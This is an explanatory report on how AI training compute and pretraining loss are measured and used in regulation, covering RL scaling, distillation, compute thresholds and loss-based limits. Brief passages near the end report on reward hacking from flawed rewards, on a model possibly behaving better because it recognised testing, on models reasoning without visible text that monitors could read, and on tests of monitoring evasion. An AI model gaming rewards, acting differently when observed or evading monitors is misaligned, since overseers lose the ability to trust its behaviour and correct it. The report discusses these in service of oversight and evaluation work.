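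Nobody has published a reliable rule for how best to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent of compute for models with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for models with 680 million. In the mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises at first and then falls as the budget grows. Extending either result to frontier models would be a guess.

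### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long reinforcement learning run from its early stages, as developers already do in pretraining. They used more than 400,000 hours on GB200 GPUs, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 rounds, they had the model attempt 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, 16 times each, and recorded the share of right answers. They fitted this curve to the results:

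**R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)**

- R(C) is the share of right answers after C units of reinforcement learning compute.
- R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the run approaches with unlimited compute.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. With that value, nearly all of the improvement falls within a narrow range of compute:

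| Compute relative to M | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 6% |
| One half | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 80% |
| Four times | 94% |
| Eight times | 98% |

Pretraining loss falls along a power law, without such a burst, and halving the avoidable loss takes about 50 times the compute. When reinforcement learning is near the ceiling of its curve, doubling the compute cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter, and almost nothing is left to gain after that.

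The curves differ partly because they measure different things. The share of right answers must stay between zero and one, so it has to flatten somewhere, while loss has no upper limit. The reinforcement learning curve also describes a single model on a fixed set of problems, whereas the model in the pretraining curve grows with the compute budget. The loss of a model of fixed size would level off too.

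Developers can raise the ceiling, A. It rose from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early setup when Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other changes only got the model to the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who relied on early results would choose the worse method for a long run.

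In the largest test, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. At 5 to 20 per cent utilisation, the full run of 100,000 GB200-hours would have used between 4.5 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6 to 25 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the S-curve against a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted almost perfectly because most runs stop well before the plateau, so a good fit to a short run is weak evidence of where its ceiling lies. Both also predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute, but did less well on programming and planning. Predicting the effect of a doubling is much easier than predicting that of a thousandfold increase, which researchers attempt with pretraining laws.

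### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". The student can train on text the teacher has generated, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information. After "she poured a cup of", a text shows only that the next word was "tea", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" was about as likely and "gravel" was much less likely.

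DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Epoch AI reports that training DistilBERT took only 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, so a total that included both would be 103 per cent of BERT's training compute.

A student model's total can depend heavily on how much of the teacher's compute it includes. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them once. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 17 times as much as training the student.

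| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 4.8 × 10²² |
| The above and the writing of the text | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| The above and 1 per cent of the teacher's training | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| The student's training, the writing and all of the teacher's training | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

The compute for the student's training alone is the easiest figure to calculate and the one people usually report, but it understates the compute a company without a teacher would need. Including all of the teacher's training fixes this, but if ten students share one teacher, adding up their totals counts the teacher's training ten times. Dividing the teacher's training in proportion to use avoids the double counting. The 1 per cent in the table is based on the teacher writing 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime, a total nobody can know in advance.

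Adding only the compute used to generate the text is the easiest extension to defend, because the developer did that work to train the student and no other model's total includes it. The figure should also include rejected text. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, generating each token that the student trains on takes 20 FLOP per teacher parameter instead of two.

Outsiders often can't do even this calculation. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, according to Denain and Wu. MiniMax could count the tokens but doesn't know how many parameters Claude uses for each one.

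Teacher models are also getting harder to distinguish from training stages. Lambert describes a recipe, used for DeepSeek V4 among others, in which the developer trains separate specialist models in different fields and then distils them into one final model. The specialists' parameters aren't part of the final model, so a strict count of the final run would leave out their reinforcement learning. But the developer trained them only to produce that model, which is a good reason to include their compute.

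### Thinking longer instead of training more

A developer can also improve results after training by letting the model write out more reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts and choose the best. Each extra token takes about 2N FLOP. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, quoted in the publication Transformer, describes a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and the compute used for answers.

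Which option takes less compute depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose that a model with 100 billion active parameters can reach a certain standard in two ways. It can be trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and write 1,000 tokens per answer, or be trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and write 10,000. The shorter training saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but every answer then takes 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP more, so the saving is used up after 50 billion answers. OpenAI has around a billion users, so it would reach that point after giving each user 50 answers. A research group that needs a million answers would use much less compute with the shorter training.

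GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of a move towards shorter answers. It scored two points higher on programming tasks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while using a third of the tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, so the cost per task was about the same. The higher price may reflect a larger model, a larger profit margin or both, so we can't tell from this comparison how much compute Astra saved. We also can't tell whether Astra took more compute to train, because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model.

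Training compute doesn't include the computation a model does in use, because the total stops growing when training ends. Developers now sell the same model at several effort levels, each with its own test scores but all with the same training FLOP figure. Generating an answer takes the same arithmetic in training and in use, but it counts towards training compute only if the model later learns from the generated tokens.

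## How well does a FLOP total predict what a model can do?

A developer that keeps its methods and training text the same can predict pretraining loss very accurately from a FLOP total. Predictions are less reliable for a rival's model or for next year's methods, and even less reliable for what the finished model can do. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several years of their own loss figures, so outsiders can now check how closely changes in loss have matched changes in ability.

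### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The losses in the table come from two Chinese news reports, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

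| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Loss hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 by this measure, and that GPT-5.5 was close to the much older GPT-4.5.

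*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the released models' loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The ratio is uncertain because the data include only 13 models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

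*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the record as evidence that pretraining had not stopped improving. The recent figures support that, but they don't show why the improvement came so suddenly.

### Why did loss start falling faster?

One possible cause is AI itself. According to 杨, Pachocki wrote that AI had begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that a rapid series of basic advances could follow as early as 2027.

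gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all that research at once and then used the larger clusters it had built in the meantime, loss would have dropped sharply without any help from AI. The timing fits, since gw puts Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra five to six months apart and the largest training runs usually take three to four months.

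Growth in compute is large enough to account for much of the fall in loss. In the 2020 scaling laws, ten times the compute multiplied loss by about 0.89. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.84 times GPT-4's, which by that rule would take about 34 times the compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 45 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the 2020 rule came from web text, not code, and doesn't account for the floor below which loss cannot fall. With a floor, the same improvement would take more compute or better methods.

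Anthropic's figures also suggest that OpenAI was partly catching up, because Anthropic had no comparable two-year gap in its pretraining progress and the decline in its loss sped up much less than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, the lowest loss among its released models fell from 0.250 to 0.237, or about 0.022 a year. Including its best unreleased model, at 0.225, raises the recent rate to 0.043 a year, 2.4 times the early rate.

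These explanations can all be partly right, and the 2027 figures should help to distinguish between them. A backlog of research can only be used once, so if it caused most of the fall, progress should slow again. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should stay fast or speed up.

### Tokenisers and a small test set

Loss per token depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77.

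OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it probably produces fewer tokens, which would raise the loss per token and hide some of GPT-4o's improvement. A 2.4 per cent change in the number of tokens would hide about a year of progress at the old rate. But the switch came two years before loss started to fall quickly, so a tokeniser change could explain the acceleration only if OpenAI made another one.

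The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI says it has little held-out data. The test text also consists entirely of code. Training models on a larger share of code would lower this loss even if the models got no better at predicting other text.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Among Anthropic's own models, ability rose during one period without any change in loss, while during another the two changed together.

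| Anthropic model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
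| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among the 2026 models, a lower loss goes with a higher score, except that the August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Loss therefore ranks models well when one company trains them within a few months of each other, probably because their post-training is similar.

Over longer periods, improvements in loss and ability have sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing. Reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time. When OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in the index, according to Radar Digital.

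Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation, published by METR on 5 December, for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. If the models with the best pretraining gain less from long reasoning than earlier ones did, their scores would rise less than expected from their losses. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

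### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic stated in December 2026, as quoted in a reply to backslashN, that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases "considerably less". These models include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some summaries describe the statement more broadly.

In the reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more, and considers a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He estimates that methods found since then make training about three times as efficient, so in that case an equally good model would now take about 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures are guesses, but they are compatible with Anthropic's statement.

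In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore groups Claude 3.7 Sonnet with at least some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in training methods. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan calling loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". Outsiders can't test that claim properly, because neither company has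 published a compute figure for each model.

### Why laws use compute thresholds

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, because it has to choose the number of parameters and tokens and reserve the chips, but it cannot test the model's abilities until the model exists. Regulators can therefore use compute to decide in advance which developers must prepare for testing. Training costs more as compute rises, so a high compute threshold leaves out most universities and small companies.

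Very large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, and the chips alone draw about 23 megawatts. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and electricity companies would know about a site that size, but they would not know what the chips were doing. Outside estimates of a run's total FLOP are often wrong by a factor of three or more.

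Better chips make large runs easier to hide. Only about 1,800 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or 26 racks, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days if the developer used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation.

The EU and two American states have written compute thresholds into law. The table lists only the main conditions and duties in each of the three laws.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Applies from | Main duties |
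|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | August 2025 | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Publish a report when releasing the model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

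In both states, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to its preamble, this includes work meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. It also counts integer operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching from floating point numbers to integers.

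### Objections to a fixed threshold

As training methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable. If training gets three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. With the tenfold yearly gain that Ho considers most likely, that reduction would take one year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute behind 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow research into better methods much.

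Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He has a point that smaller developers could cross it, since the final run for a 10²⁵ FLOP model costs roughly $6 million to $19 million at 2026 rental prices, which many start-ups can afford. Legislators can address his objection by adding a revenue condition, as California and New York did for some of their duties.

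The number of models above any fixed compute threshold is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A single threshold cannot suit every regulator, because one that wants to examine only the few most advanced models would have to keep raising it, while one concerned about a particular dangerous ability would have to keep lowering it.

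A FLOP spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than another FLOP of pretraining, but the EU and California count both toward the same total. OpenAI probably increased the total only modestly to get from GPT-4o to o3, so the two models could easily fall on the same side of a threshold.

Distilled models can stay far below a threshold. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on a trillion tokens generated by a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The total is less than a tenth of the European threshold, even if it includes the compute used to generate the tokens, as the EU's preamble suggests it should. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if their compute cost more than $5 million.

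Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. The EU AI Act uses its threshold this way. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP after considering other evidence, such as its test scores and number of users, and a developer above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also amend the threshold. In California, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. These provisions answer the objections only if officials act quickly, since a threshold could be badly out of date within a year or two.

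### Should limits depend on loss instead?

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not train past a limit until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

The case for judging a model by its loss rests on the idea that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. An ideal code uses one bit for a token with a probability of one half and three bits for a token with a probability of one eighth, so a model that predicts better can store the same text in less space. Pachocki argues that prompting and reinforcement learning mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training to predict text. Loss summarises that intelligence in one number, doesn't reach a maximum score as ordinary benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning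 begins. Unlike a FLOP total, it also reflects better methods and better text.

Pachocki links new abilities to particular levels of OpenAI's loss, with fluent conversation at about 0.99, effective written reasoning at 0.91, and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At METR's recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with a year and a half at the old rate.

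But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at a loss of 0.70 could therefore come too late to prevent a dangerous ability, or it could stop harmless progress. Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss possible on this text. If models are close to it, small further reductions could bring large gains in ability.

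Developers would also need a common way to measure loss. Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim notes, so Anthropic's models have a lower loss per token and would seem closer to any shared limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that. Developers would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

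### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks loss on its own is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models would keep improving if their loss stopped falling. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, index scores at a fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or mixed data. If the result also held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The result may not hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining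 would probably put more work into everything else.

Developers could also make their loss look worse without making the final product worse. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use a test text whose format the model has rarely seen. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so this would have almost no effect on sales. To lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and an auditor could more easily detect misreporting.

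Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developer did not want. Lorica notes the related problem that companies could use the time to find better ways to train.

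Anthropic's evidence that larger base models are safer comes from four models that went through post-training together. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell with size, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are too few to establish whether larger base models are safer.

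Better pretraining could make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

### Testing what models can do

Anthropic wants to keep using loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model. 机器之心 reports that the tests would measure overall capability, whether a model can evade monitoring, how much it speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved in that research. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test unreleased models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this arrangement.

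Such tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute or loss. Their results also reflect the effects of efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and distillation on the finished model. However, evaluators can test only for abilities they have thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Scores also depend on the settings used to run a model. Kaplan compared GPT-6.2 Astra's index score of 176.4 with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in a public one.

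Testing also comes late, because a developer may already be using a finished model internally to build the next one by the time evaluators can examine it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has therefore suggested that companies wait some days before using a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators have time to test it.
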